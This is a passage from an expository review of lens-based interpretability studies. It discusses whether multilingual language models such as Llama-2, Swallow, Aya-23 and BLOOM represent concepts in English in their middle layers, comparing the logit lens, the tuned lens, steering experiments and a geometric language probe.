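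These experiments are good evidence that the lens draws on information the model uses, but they don't test whether the lens's output correctly describes that information. Suppose a direction in the middle layers encodes "flower", the model later turns it into 花, and the lens has learned to map it directly to 花. Erasing the direction would lower the probability of 花 in both the lens's output and the model's, so the lens would pass the test despite mislabeling the direction.

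### Training can remove the English

Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens to search for English inside Llama-2 because training a map to predict the non-English answer from the middle layers would, as they put it, "optimize away" the signal they were looking for.

The toy model with the tokens "flower" and 花 shows the problem. The logit lens reads the hidden state (2, 1, 5) as "flower" with 73% probability. Now put a map in front of it that swaps the first two numbers:

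$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\\5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\5\end{pmatrix}$$

The lens now assigns 花 a probability of 73%. The hidden state hasn't changed, and if the model's answer is 花, the loss has gone down.

A real tuned lens couldn't get away with this particular map, because it has to use one map per layer for every text. On English text the swap would turn correct readings of "flower" into 花. But there is a map that does well on both. Say the third number is 5 when the answer should be in Chinese and 0 when it should be in English, and let the map add the third number to the second:

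$$A' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A'\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\\5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\6\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A'\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

For the Chinese answer the lens now returns 花 with 98% probability, and for the English answer it still returns "flower" with 73%. The map makes the same change to (2, 1, 5) that the next layer makes in the toy model. For a full vocabulary, a map of this kind would let the flower concept raise the scores of both words and a language signal raise the scores of Chinese tokens in general. So the objection applies wherever a hidden state contains both the content and the language of the answer in a form that addition can combine, even if the lens hasn't overfitted.

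Training the lens on more languages doesn't help with this. *Indic-TunedLens* (2026) trains on text in Indian languages, again with the model's final prediction as the target. That should improve predictions in those languages, but it also further trains the map to go directly to the non-English word.

Bayazit and colleagues compared the two lenses on the same hidden states. They gave several models exam questions in languages other than English, generated short continuations from intermediate layers and had a classifier identify the language. Compared with the logit lens, the tuned lens shifted probability from English towards the language of the question. They suspect that it partly replaces evidence about the intermediate language with the language of the final output, as Wendler and colleagues had predicted. The comparison can't distinguish this from another explanation, that the tuned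 lens removed some English that the logit lens had put there. This may be the case because their geometric method, which bypasses the unembedding matrix, also found less English.

The same problem affects intermediate steps in reasoning. If a model works out a country to name its capital, and the capital is already predictable from the middle layers, training rewards the lens for returning the capital instead of the country. Barez and colleagues, citing 2026 experiments by Gurnee and colleagues, report that the tuned lens skips intermediate computation more than the logit lens does.

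### What a tuned reading can still show

The tuned lens's prediction at an early layer can differ from the model's final answer. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models prompts with incorrectly labelled examples, which tend to make a model answer wrongly. The tuned lens's predictions were most accurate at an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer. A fixed affine map can learn how later layers usually change a hidden state, but it can't reproduce everything those layers do with an unusual prompt.

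*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) found something similar with sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process that produces symbols according to a state one can't observe directly. Because the process is known, researchers can calculate the best possible prediction at each position. Tuned-lens readings came close to that prediction in early to middle layers and moved slightly away from it in later ones. The lens learned only from the language model's own output, so the better predictions must have come from the language model's hidden states and not from the lens's training.

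A tuned lens can therefore provide stronger evidence for English in the middle layers than against it. If it returns 花 there, that is little evidence about whether the hidden state is closer to English, to Chinese or to neither. If it still returns "flower", training has failed to remove the English, and the result deserves more weight than the same reading from a logit lens. This applies only to the specific word, because when a hidden state contains nothing the lens can use, the reading that minimises the loss is the model's average output, which on mostly English text means common English words.

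This also matters for early layers, where the tuned lens tends to return common tokens and the logit lens rare ones. Gupta and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens artificially favours common tokens. Their results held after the change they made to test this, and they conclude that the readings reflect information in those layers. Even so, a reading of "the" at layer 2 is weak evidence that the model has considered a particular continuation.

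In one example, a tuned reading shows what looks like an abstract step. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, gave a 12-layer model the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", and the model completed it with "worst". Through the logit lens, the outputs of individual layers showed nothing relevant until layer 9. Through the tuned lens, "worst" appeared in the feed-forward output at layer 3 and "opposite" at layer 5. "Opposite" describes the relation between "best" and "worst" but is not a candidate for the next word, and there is no obvious reason why training would produce it. Oskin also reports that decoding accuracy in the middle layers rose from about 0.05–0.08 with the logit lens to 0.30–0.36 with a learned linear lens.

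All this comes from a single-author preprint about one training run of a 125-million-parameter model, with components that Oskin designed to be easy to interpret. Even so, about 35% of the model's feed-forward units didn't correspond to any nameable category under either lens. The preprint gives the accuracy figures only in passing. The comparison between the lenses isn't quite fair either, because Oskin read the logit lens at the end of the prompt but the tuned lens at whichever position gave the most relevant result. The sentence is also famous, and when Belrose and colleagues ran Pythia 12B on the same opening, the readings became very confident at early layers, which they took as a sign of memorisation. The example shows that a tuned lens can return a word for a relation, but showing that this is typical would take many more prompts and a fixed rule for choosing positions.

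A reading may also contain information that its top tokens don't show. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three vision-language models images of simple objects and asked questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. They kept only the tuned-lens scores for "Yes" and "No" at each layer, fewer than a hundred numbers per image, and trained linear predictors to recover facts that the question hadn't asked about. For the number of other objects in the image, the average error in Qwen3-VL-8B was 0.60 using the best hidden state, 1.13 using these scores, and 1.78 using only the final "Yes" and "No" scores. A baseline without any of this information had an average error of 2.00.

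So a good deal of information survives the projection, even into the scores of two tokens unrelated to counting. But recovering it takes a trained predictor that uses the scores from all the layers together. Tuned-lens scores from a single intermediate layer were nearly always significantly worse predictors than the final layer's scores. The study involved no translation and used lenses trained only on text, so it provides no direct evidence about concepts shared across languages.

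The untrained lens may work better than the tuned lens for choosing where to change a hidden state. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* used both lenses to pick the layer of Gemma 2 2B at which adding a vector would most raise the probability of a desired answer. The tuned lens did well only on geography, despite its higher scores in the middle layers. The paper attributes this to the added vector reaching the output through the model's own normalisation and unembedding matrix, without passing through the tuned lens's learned map.

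## Lens studies of prompts in several languages

Studies of multilingual prompts mostly use the plain logit lens, because training a tuned lens can remove English from its readings. The debate began with Wendler and colleagues, who ran several hundred prompts through Llama-2, including the "fleur" prompt. Later groups reused their design on models trained on other mixes of languages, and the language of the readings changed with the mix.

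### The prompts and the words

It is often unclear which language a token belongs to. For example, "an" is common in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues avoided this problem by writing prompts with one obvious next word and tracking only that word and its English equivalent. They found 139 Chinese words, mostly nouns, that are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations. They translated these words into German, French and Russian and dropped any translation that began with the same token as the English word, such as "photographier", which starts with "photo". That left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words.

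They used the words in three tasks. The translation task has the format of the "fleur" prompt. In the repetition task, the model sees four words, each written twice, and has to copy a fifth. In the cloze task, it sees two solved examples and then has to fill a gap in a sentence, for example one about something that people give as a gift and that grows in gardens. GPT-4 wrote these sentences in English, and DeepL translated them into the other languages. The cloze task is the most demanding of the three because the prompt doesn't contain the missing word in any language.

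At each layer, the researchers applied the logit lens at the last position of the prompt and recorded the probability of the correct word and of its English equivalent. When a word could be split into several tokens, they added the probabilities of all tokens that could begin it, so "f", "fl" and "flow" would all count towards "flower".

The three sizes of Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, with 32, 40 and 80 layers respectively) showed the same pattern for translation and cloze prompts with Chinese answers. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had any noticeable probability. The English word's probability rose sharply around the middle and then declined. The Chinese word's probability grew slowly, overtook the English word's, and jumped in the last five layers. When the model translated from German, French or Russian, the probability of the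 source-language word stayed at zero throughout, so the lens wasn't just returning the input.

The pattern also held for the other answer languages and for Mistral 7B, a model from outside the Llama family. It even held for translation into Estonian, although only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token. The smallest Llama-2 got none of the answers right on the Estonian cloze task. Copying was the exception, since the Chinese and Estonian words rose in probability without English rising first.

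### Entropy and token energy

Following two words leaves out the other 31,998 tokens, so Wendler and colleagues also computed the entropy of each reading:

$$H = -\sum_t P(t)\,\log_2 P(t)$$

A reading that spread its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary would have an entropy of about 15 bits. An entropy of 14 bits corresponds to an even spread over about 16,000 tokens, and an entropy of 1 to 2 bits to an even spread over two to four tokens.

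Their other measure, **token energy**, estimates how much of a hidden state the unembedding matrix can pick up. It starts from the cosine between the hidden state $h$ and the matrix row $u_t$ for each token, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average squared cosine over all $v$ tokens is then divided by the average squared cosine between the tokens themselves:

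$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_{t}\cos^2(h, u_t)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{s,t}\cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

The energy $E(h)$ is the square root of this. A typical token vector would score about 100%, and a hidden state perpendicular to every token vector would score 0%.

In the toy model with "flower" at (1, 0, 0) and 花 at (0, 1, 0), the hidden state (2, 1, 5) has squared cosines of 4/30 and 1/30 with the two tokens, which average 1/12. The average squared cosine between the token vectors, counting each with itself, is 1/2. Dividing 1/12 by 1/2 gives $E^2$ = 1/6, which is the share of the hidden state's squared length that lies along the two token axes. The energy $E$ is therefore about 41%. The next layer changes the hidden state to (2, 6, 0), which lies entirely in the plane of the two token axes, so the energy rises to 100%.

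For translation into Chinese, the 70-billion-parameter model went through three phases:

| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

Wendler and colleagues also plotted the path of each hidden state in two dimensions for German-to-Chinese translation. The paths pass through a cluster of English tokens before they reach a Chinese one. The plot isn't independent evidence, because they defined the distance between a hidden state and a token as the negative logarithm of the token's probability in the lens. But it suggests that English tokens as a group, not only the correct one, gain probability.

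### From the three phases to a concept space

The concept space is a proposed explanation for the measured entropies, energies and probabilities. On this account, layers 1–40 join word fragments into words and words into larger units, but do little to predict the next token. In layers 41–70, the hidden state encodes a concept that lies near the tokens for it in every language, and nearest to the English ones. Layers 71–80 select the word in the target language and discard whatever is no longer needed for the prediction, which raises the token energy.

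Wendler and colleagues illustrate the idea with a sphere. Tokens lie along its equator, with English on the left and Chinese on the right, and the front-to-back direction represents meaning (in their example, how sweet something is). Height represents everything else the model has to store. The hidden state starts at the north pole, moves to the correct meaning on the English side, and then follows the equator to the Chinese side. They present the sphere as a highly simplified sketch and didn't fit it to the data.

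The token energy is their best argument against the translator account. If Llama-2 produced an English answer in its middle layers the way it produces a Chinese answer in its final layers, the energy should rise when English becomes more probable than Chinese. It stays at about 20% and rises only when Chinese becomes more probable than English. So the model probably doesn't complete an English output and then translate it. But a hidden state could still encode an English word in some other form, along with a lot of context, and have equally low energy.

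The energy is about the same in layers 1–40 as in layers 41–70, so it gives little evidence of where a concept space would begin. The entropy does change at layer 41, but a small change in the hidden state can produce a large drop in entropy. By the researchers' figures, a normalised hidden state is about 90 units long and a typical token row about 1.52. If the cosine between the hidden state and the row for "flower" is 0.1, the logit is about 90 × 1.52 × 0.1, or nearly 14. If every other token had a logit of zero, "flower" would get over 95% of the probability. Yet the component pointing towards "flower" would make up only 1% of the hidden state's squared length, and one such token among 32,000 would hardly affect the average that defines the energy.

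The English phase may therefore rest on a small part of the hidden state. The rest could encode a concept, but it could also encode the format of the prompt, the instruction to answer in Chinese, or material for later attention steps. The energy is still only 30% at the last layers, where the model has clearly settled on a word, so a low value alone isn't evidence of abstraction. The researchers found that "flower" gets a higher logit than 花 and explained this by placing the concept space "closer to English", but their measurements don't separately establish that explanation. They acknowledge that they know little about the structure of the proposed space, and that anything in the hidden state unrelated to the next token adds noise to their lens analysis.

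The study is strong evidence that content is readable early, since the correct English word appears for many prompts that contain no English, but it is only weak evidence that languages share this content. Wendler and colleagues conclude that English is a pivot in a semantic sense and not in a purely lexical one, which is more cautious than the popular version of their result.

### Nouns, verbs and grammatical words

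Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, had four newer models write whole sentences instead of supplying a single missing noun. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Le bateau naviguait en douceur sur l'", and it continued "eau au calme du lac. Le soleil". In the middle layers, the lens returned English words for the three nouns, "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but not for "du" and "le".

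The results are more mixed for a Dutch example about people growing their own food. The pronoun "they" and the verb for "grow" appeared in English, but the conjunction "en" never appeared as "and". The researchers also count "fruit", but the word is the same in both languages, so its appearance doesn't show which language the lens found. "Growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote the Dutch verb, which the researchers take as a possible sign that the model plans words in advance.

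To measure how common this is, they had each model write 720 sentences. For every word, they gave GPT-4o the English words that the lens had found and asked it to rate the closest match from 1 to 5. They counted a word as routed through English if the rating was at least 4, "a close synonym". They checked 100 ratings by hand. When the models wrote Mandarin, the share of words routed through English was 71% in Google's Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Cohere's Aya-23-35B, which covers 23 languages.

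These percentages come from a looser test than the one on Llama-2, which required the right English word to score higher than its Chinese equivalent. This test only requires the word to appear somewhere in a list, and near-synonyms count. A worked example in GPT-4o's instructions treats "how" as a good match for the Dutch "waarop", which means "on which". Some matches will be accidental, and comparing each word with the list from a different sentence would show how many. The differences between the models are more informative than the absolute figures because all four went through the same procedure.

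The lens returned an English equivalent more often for nouns and verbs than for other words. In Llama and Aya, it seldom did so for prepositions, determiners and conjunctions. Schut and colleagues conclude that models choose content words in a space close to English and handle grammatical words in the language of the prompt. Grammatical words may also have less to translate. "Du" combines "of" and "the", and its form depends on the gender of the French noun that follows, so it has no exact English equivalent for the lens to return. A model that holds concepts in its middle layers and adds grammar later would produce much the same pattern.

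They suggest that models with less multilingual training, or with fewer parameters, use English more. The first suggestion fits Gemma, which uses English the most, and Aya, which uses it the least. Size is a poor explanation, because Aya has half as many parameters as Llama but uses English less.

### Steering with English vectors

Readings alone can't show that the English-like content affects what the model writes, so Schut and colleagues also changed the hidden states. In steering, one adds a vector to a hidden state while the model is running:

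$$h^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h^{(\ell)} + \gamma\, v_\ell$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the strength, and $v_\ell$ is the difference between hidden states for two sets of texts, for example sentences about love minus sentences about hate. The researchers wrote ten sentences and ten prompts for each of 72 words in each of five languages. From the sentences in one language they computed a topic vector, such as one for "animal". They added this vector and a second one that pushed the model towards the desired output language. They counted a trial as a success if the generated sentence contained the target word and didn't break down into stuttering.

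They used five held-out words to choose steering strengths of 5 for the topic and 10 for the language. They tried the topic vector at every fifth layer and reported results for the best layers. On average, steering worked at 20% to 40% of layers. Vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in, and were the least sensitive to the choice of layer.

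The paper argues that the concept space must be centred on English, because vectors from all languages should work equally well in a universal space. This doesn't follow, because English vectors would also work best in a neutral space if every topic vector were the same language-neutral direction plus some noise, and the noise were smallest in the language the model knows best. The topic vectors for one concept in different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so they point in much the same direction. A vector made from English sentences that gets a model to write about animals in Dutch is better evidence for shared content than any lens reading.

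However, adding a language vector brought the topic vectors closer together, so part of the difference between them is systematic rather than noise, and has to do with language.

A related experiment looked at capital cities. If the hidden state for "the capital of Canada" is the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for English, and the Dutch version is the same except for the language part, then a mixture of the two should keep Ottawa intact:

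$$\alpha\,(c + l_{\text{Dutch}}) + (1-\alpha)\,(c + l_{\text{English}}) = c + \alpha\, l_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\, l_{\text{English}}$$

Schut and colleagues mixed hidden states in this way for several pairs of languages. For most models, accuracy stayed between the accuracies for the two languages, while the language of the answer changed, with a general leaning towards English. This result fits the sum. But both hidden states in each mixture lead to Ottawa, so the model might answer correctly even if the two languages encoded it in unrelated ways. Patching experiments with two prompts about different concepts are a harder test.

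While Llama wrote a Dutch sentence about a woman who likes shopping and chatting with her friends, the lens also decoded unrelated vulgar Dutch words from its middle layers. Since some readable tokens are irrelevant to the sentence, one can't assume that the relevant ones are steps towards it.

### Models trained largely on Japanese

If English leads in the middle layers because it dominates the training text, another dominant language should be able to take its place. In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested this with three models, each with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers. The first was Llama-2. The second, Swallow, is Llama-2 trained further on 100 billion tokens, 90% Japanese and 10% English. The third, LLM-jp, was trained from scratch on equal amounts of Japanese and English.

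They reused the three tasks with 166 words in English, French, Japanese and Chinese. Chinese and Japanese share many characters, so they kept only words that the two languages write differently, such as 原則 and 原则 for "principle". Most of these words take more than one token. For each layer, the researchers therefore read the probability of the first token, fed that token to the model, read the probability of the second, and multiplied:

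$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

When the answer was in Japanese, Llama-2's middle layers again favored English. Swallow's middle layers gave noticeable probability to Japanese as well as English. In LLM-jp's middle layers, Japanese dominated, and English was almost absent when the model repeated a Japanese word or filled a gap in a Japanese sentence.

French and Chinese answers are more revealing, because neither language made up a substantial share of LLM-jp's training text. Its middle layers favoured Japanese before a Chinese answer and English before a French one. Swallow mixed Japanese and English, with more weight on English. When it translated between French and Chinese, however, it gave Japanese more probability if the answer was in French than if it was in Chinese, the reverse of LLM-jp's pattern. Zhong and colleagues suspect that Swallow's training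 text contained some French–Chinese word pairs, but say this is hard to verify.

They also asked, in Japanese, which month the Japanese school year starts in. The answer is April. Llama-2's middle layers favoured September or "nine", the usual answer for American schools, and the Japanese for "four" appeared only in the later layers. "Nine" appeared once in Swallow, at layer 36, and never in LLM-jp. If the middle layers used a language-neutral concept space, we would expect them to favour the right month under its English name, so English seems to influence more than the choice of word here. But this is one question from a small set, and September may just be the most common answer in training text about schools.

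The researchers used 30 English–Japanese word pairs to test whether language is a separable component. For each pair, they subtracted Swallow's hidden state at layer 26, where the lens usually gave English, from the one at layer 40. When they added the average difference to the state at layer 26, the top tokens became Japanese. One fixed vector therefore accounts for much of the switch between languages, at least in the lens readings.

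They found that the vector is large in only a few entries, which they interpret as dimensions for language identity. These entries could also be outliers like the two in Pythia 12B, whose size depends on the layer. A subtraction across 14 layers would pick up such outliers even if they were unrelated to language.

### Models with a more even mixture

English made up only 31.3% of BLOOM's training text, far less than in Llama-2's. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) compared the smallest BLOOM model (560 million parameters) with Llama-2 7B on factual questions such as "What is the capital of Canada?". Their set of 2,619 facts covers 17 languages, and they tested Llama-2 in 12 of them and BLOOM in 7.

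In both models, the correct answer rose in the ranking simultaneously in English and the question's language, starting at layer 12 in Llama-2 and layer 15 in BLOOM. From layer 28 in Llama-2 and layer 19 in BLOOM, the English answer fell while the answer in the question's language kept rising. The researchers also used a classifier to identify the language of the top ten tokens at each layer. English dominated the middle and upper layers of Llama-2. In BLOOM, the top tokens in these layers came from a mixture of languages, mainly English, French, Spanish, German and other Latin-alphabet languages, even for questions in Chinese.

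The exact proportions in BLOOM are unreliable, because a classifier can't easily identify a language from a single token and many word fragments occur in several European languages. The logit lens is also known to work badly on BLOOM, where it often returns the input token. But if the lens were only returning the input, the mixture of languages would have changed with the language of the question, and it stayed much the same. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model holds facts in a space of its own that doesn't match any single language.

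The most useful cases are wrong answers. When Llama-2 was asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the lens ranked "Ottawa" first in the middle layers, but the model answered 多伦多 ("Toronto"). A model that settled on an English answer and then translated it would have written the Chinese name for Ottawa. In questions that the models answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language, it was common for the correct answer to rise in the middle layers as usual and for a wrong one to overtake it in the last layers.

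The researchers then replaced Llama-2's last layers, from layer 30 on, with a linear map for each language, fitted to correctly answered questions. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1%. In BLOOM, where the maps replaced the layers from 21 on, it rose from 43.2% to 51.7%. This is good evidence that the last layers introduce some of the errors. When the researchers instead translated the lens's top tokens at the same layers, accuracy was only 13.9% for Llama-2. This isn't a fair test of the English phase, because the switch of languages has already begun by layer 30, but it shows that the hidden state contains much more information than its top tokens.

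Aya-23 is a cleaner case of balanced training, since Cohere built it for 23 languages from the start. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compared its 8-billion-parameter version with Llama 3.1 8B and Chinese-LLaMA-2 7B, a Llama 2 model further trained extensively on Chinese, on single-word translation in 54 combinations of languages. When Aya translated from English to Chinese, layers 20 to 27 gave probability to several languages at once, including Japanese. Llama gave most of the probability to English until the end, while Chinese-LLaMA gave most of it to Chinese.

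Trinley and colleagues suggest that Aya draws on languages related to the target, but English was still clearly the strongest language. The example isn't ideal for finding a pivot, because the word to translate was already in English. The Japanese in it is also hard to interpret because a single character can begin both a Chinese word and its Japanese equivalent, even though the word list keeps overlap between languages low.

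Over all 54 combinations, the probability that the lens gave a language across the layers differed significantly between Aya and Llama for eight of 13 languages. The language of the answer affected the readings more than the language of the question. A language's probability changed significantly for 12 of the 13 languages when the answer was in that language, but for only seven when the question was.

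### A model that reasons in Japanese

Newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, usually in English. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) examines what happens when a model learns to do this in Japanese. Jinnai started with a version of Qwen-3-8B that had further training on Japanese text. It is also called Swallow because it comes from the same project as the Llama-2-based model of that name. Jinnai then trained this Swallow with reinforcement learning that rewarded Japanese reasoning and correct answers. The resulting model, CAT-Thinking, reasons in Japanese on every benchmark tested, even when the question is in English. Qwen-3-8B and the Swallow version of it don't reason in Japanese on most English questions.

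Jinnai applied the logit lens to the first token of the reasoning, using 50 prompts from most of the benchmarks. On English science questions, Qwen-3 shifted to English at an earlier layer than Swallow and CAT-Thinking. Those two followed similar curves until the last few layers, where Swallow shifted toward English and CAT-Thinking shifted away from it. The curves separate tokens only into English and non-English, because Chinese and Japanese share too many characters. Jinnai also checked the tokens by hand. CAT-Thinking's seemed mostly Japanese from early on, while Qwen-3 and Swallow produced a lot of Chinese.

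Jinnai concludes that the change isn't a surface effect. The curves could equally support the opposite view, since Swallow and CAT-Thinking differ most clearly in the final layers. The first token is also a poor place to measure, because CAT-Thinking learned in training to open its reasoning with a stock sentence asking whether it may solve the problem. It does this 99.6% of the time on these science questions, so a reading at the first token shows how the model prepares that sentence and doesn't show which language it uses to work on the science.

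### Which language appears, and when

| Model | Training mix | Prompt | Language read in the middle layers | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, 13B, 70B | 89.7% English | Translation, cloze | English (layers 41–70 of 80 in the 70B model) | Wendler and colleagues |
| Swallow 13B | Llama-2, then 90% Japanese and 10% English | Translation, repetition, cloze | English and Japanese | Zhong and colleagues |
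| LLM-jp 13B | 50% English, 50% Japanese | Translation, repetition, cloze | Mainly Japanese for Japanese and Chinese answers, English for French ones | Zhong and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 27B | Mainly English | Open-ended sentences | English match for 71% of Mandarin words, at any layer | Schut and colleagues |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 languages | Open-ended sentences | English match for 41% of Mandarin words, at any layer | Schut and colleagues |
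| BLOOM 560M | 31.3% English | Factual questions | Mixture, mostly of languages in the Latin alphabet | Wang and colleagues |
| Aya-23-8B | 23 languages, balanced | Word translation | English strongest, with several others (layers 20–27) | Trinley and colleagues |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 7B | Llama-2, then largely Chinese | Word translation | Chinese, in most layers | Trinley and colleagues |
| Qwen-3-8B | General mix; reasons mostly in English | First token of reasoning | English, with many Chinese tokens | Jinnai |
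| CAT-Thinking 8B | Qwen-3, then Japanese text and Japanese reasoning | First token of reasoning | Apparently Japanese | Jinnai |

In these models, lens readings of the middle layers tend to be in the language that dominated the training. The best evidence comes from the further-trained versions of Llama-2, which share an architecture and a starting point and differ mainly in the added text. But the further training also added Japanese or Chinese tokens to the vocabulary, so the output matrix changed along with the hidden states, and the readings depend on both.

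A language's share of the training data explains the lens readings least well in balanced models. If share alone determined the readings, English should not stand out in Aya-23, but it is still the strongest language there. Cohere hasn't published the training text, so English may have had a larger share than "balanced" suggests. Training share also doesn't explain why grammatical words mostly skip the English phase, or why the language of the answer matters so much in LLM-jp and Aya.

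The effect of the answer's language is compatible with a common concept space if the hidden state is roughly a language-neutral meaning plus a signal that varies with the target language. A signal that favours Chinese tokens would probably favour Japanese ones too, because the two languages share many characters and LLM-jp's output matrix is much better trained on Japanese than on Chinese. The lens would then return a Japanese word on the way to a Chinese answer even if the model never represented that word. But the readings would be the same if the model really did translate through whichever of its two main languages was closer to the target.

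## Is the English in the middle layers produced by the lens?

When the logit lens returns "flower" partway through a translation from French to Chinese, the model might really be passing through English on its way to 花. Or its hidden state might belong to no language, and the lens might return an English word because it has to return some word. On this second view, called the artifact argument, the hidden state still contains the idea of a flower, but the language of the reading isn't evidence of how the model represents that idea.

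### How a neutral vector could read as English

The argument has four steps.

1. The logit lens can only return vocabulary tokens, even for a perfectly language-neutral hidden state.
2. The tokens at the top tend to be those whose rows in the unembedding matrix point in nearly the same direction as the hidden state. For a flower concept, these would be words for "flower" in various languages.
3. The English word has an advantage over the others. Llama-2's training text contained almost 700 times as much English as Chinese, so training had far more chances to adjust the row for "flower" than the row for 花. Frequent English words also tend to have a token of their own, while many words in other languages are split into fragments that match their meaning poorly.
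4. The softmax turns a small advantage into a large one. If "flower" has a logit of 10 and 花 a logit of 8, "flower" is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable. Between the two of them, the lens shows 88% English and 12% Chinese.

With the vector lengths that Wendler and colleagues measured in the largest Llama-2, a difference in cosine of only 0.015 produces a gap of 2 logits. For nearly perpendicular vectors, that is less than one degree. The length of a word's row also affects its logit. Suppose the rows for two words match the hidden state's direction equally well, each with a cosine of 0.1, but one row is a standard deviation (0.23) longer than the other. The word with the longer row again leads by about 2 logits.

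This is closer to Wendler and colleagues' explanation than it may seem, since they place the concept space nearer to English tokens than to Chinese ones. But the cosine between a concept and a token depends on both vectors, so the lens would give the same readings whether the concepts leaned towards English or training had moved the English rows of the unembedding matrix towards neutral concepts. We would expect English to influence what the model does next with a concept only in the first case.

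### Comparing the lens with a geometric method

In September 2026, Bayazit and colleagues published the most direct test of the artifact argument, a comparison of lens and geometry. Each of their methods takes a hidden state and assigns a probability to every candidate language on a list. There is no known right answer to check the estimates against.

Some of the methods decode tokens. For copying, gap-filling and translation tasks, which have known answers, the researchers scored each language as Wendler and colleagues had. Ordinary text has no single right continuation, so they decoded short continuations through the logit lens or the tuned lens and classified their language. To produce these, they either took the top token at each step or sampled five continuations from the more probable tokens.

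The geometric method doesn't use the unembedding matrix at all. For each layer, the researchers collected hidden states from up to 100 texts per language, kept the directions that account for 98% of the variation, and fitted a Gaussian to each language. A Gaussian here is a cloud of points with a centre $\mu_k$ and a spread $\Sigma_k$. The probability that a new hidden state $h$ belongs to language $k$ is then

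$$q(k) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(h;\,\mu_k, \Sigma_k)}{\sum_m \mathcal{N}(h;\,\mu_m, \Sigma_m)}$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the density of a language's cloud at $h$.

**Dominance** is the highest probability that a method gives to any language. A **pivot** occurs when the most probable language isn't the language of the task, and the **pivot rate** is the share of prompts for which this happens. Suppose that, for a Turkish question, the lens gives probabilities of 0.5 to English, 0.3 to Turkish and 0.2 to French, while the geometric method gives 0.6 to Turkish, 0.25 to French and 0.15 to English. The lens has a dominance of 0.5 and shows a pivot to English, while the geometric method has a dominance of 0.6 and shows no pivot.

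The researchers tested up to 12 models and ranked them by accuracy on INCLUDE, a set of exam questions in many languages. Llama-2 7B scored 27.7%, barely more than GPT-2 XL's 25.9%. Aya-23-8B scored 40.1%, and Apertus-8B, an open model built for many languages, scored 53.1%. The data included 16,146 translation prompts in nine languages, parallel sentences in up to 21 languages (27 with an extension), and 882 INCLUDE questions in ten non-English languages.

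On the translation prompts, Llama-2 often kept a relatively high probability for the English word even when neither the source nor the target language was English. The effect was weaker in Aya-23 and weaker still in Apertus. On ordinary text, the logit lens assigned substantially more probability to English than on the tasks with known answers. So the amount of English found depends on the scoring as well as the model.

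The lens and the geometric method differed most for moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1 8B, where the lens still showed a lot of English and the geometric method already favoured the language of the question. For Apertus, both gave English little probability. But the geometric method also found pivots to languages other than English, and these made up nearly all the pivots it found in Apertus.

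It found a mixture of pivots to English and to other languages in Llama-2, and a marked rise in pivots to English in Aya-23 that faded in later layers. The unembedding matrix can't have produced these pivots, which is evidence against the view that the English comes entirely from the lens.

A version of the first step in the artifact argument also applies to the geometric method, however. Its probabilities must add up to 1 over the candidate languages, so it can't show that a hidden state belongs to none of them. With 21 candidates instead of nine, dominance generally fell and pivots became more common. The subject of the exam questions and whether the model had been trained to follow instructions made little difference by comparison.

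A low English reading from this method is also weak evidence that the model avoids English, because the method measures which language's texts usually produce similar hidden states. Suppose a model translated every Turkish text into English by layer 15 but kept some trace of the original language. The Turkish Gaussian at layer 15 would be fitted to those translated hidden states. The method would still assign a new one to Turkish, since it could be closer to other translated Turkish texts than to texts originally in English.

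The researchers also followed Apertus-8B and OLMo-2-7B, whose training was mainly in English, through ten checkpoints from 210 billion to about 4 trillion training tokens. To exclude small fluctuations, they counted only pivots with a probability of at least 0.6. In OLMo, the geometric method separated the languages clearly from the first checkpoint and found few such pivots. The lens results took the first 20% to 30% of training to settle, and the pivots it found slowly became more common. In Apertus, both methods changed sharply between about 20% and 40% of training, after which dominance in the late layers reached about 0.9. But throughout training the two methods seldom agreed on which language was dominant, especially for Apertus, so similar averages can hide disagreement on individual prompts.

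Bayazit and colleagues conclude that "the choice of probe is itself part of the claim", where a probe is any method for reading a hidden state. They don't conclude that the English is an artifact, and they acknowledge that they can't say which probe best reflects the model's internal computation. They tested only one geometric method, mostly on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and carried out no interventions.

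### Words that need several tokens

If English gets its advantage from having better tokens, the detour through English should be weakest in languages whose words are also single tokens. In Wendler and colleagues' word lists, 100% of the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian.

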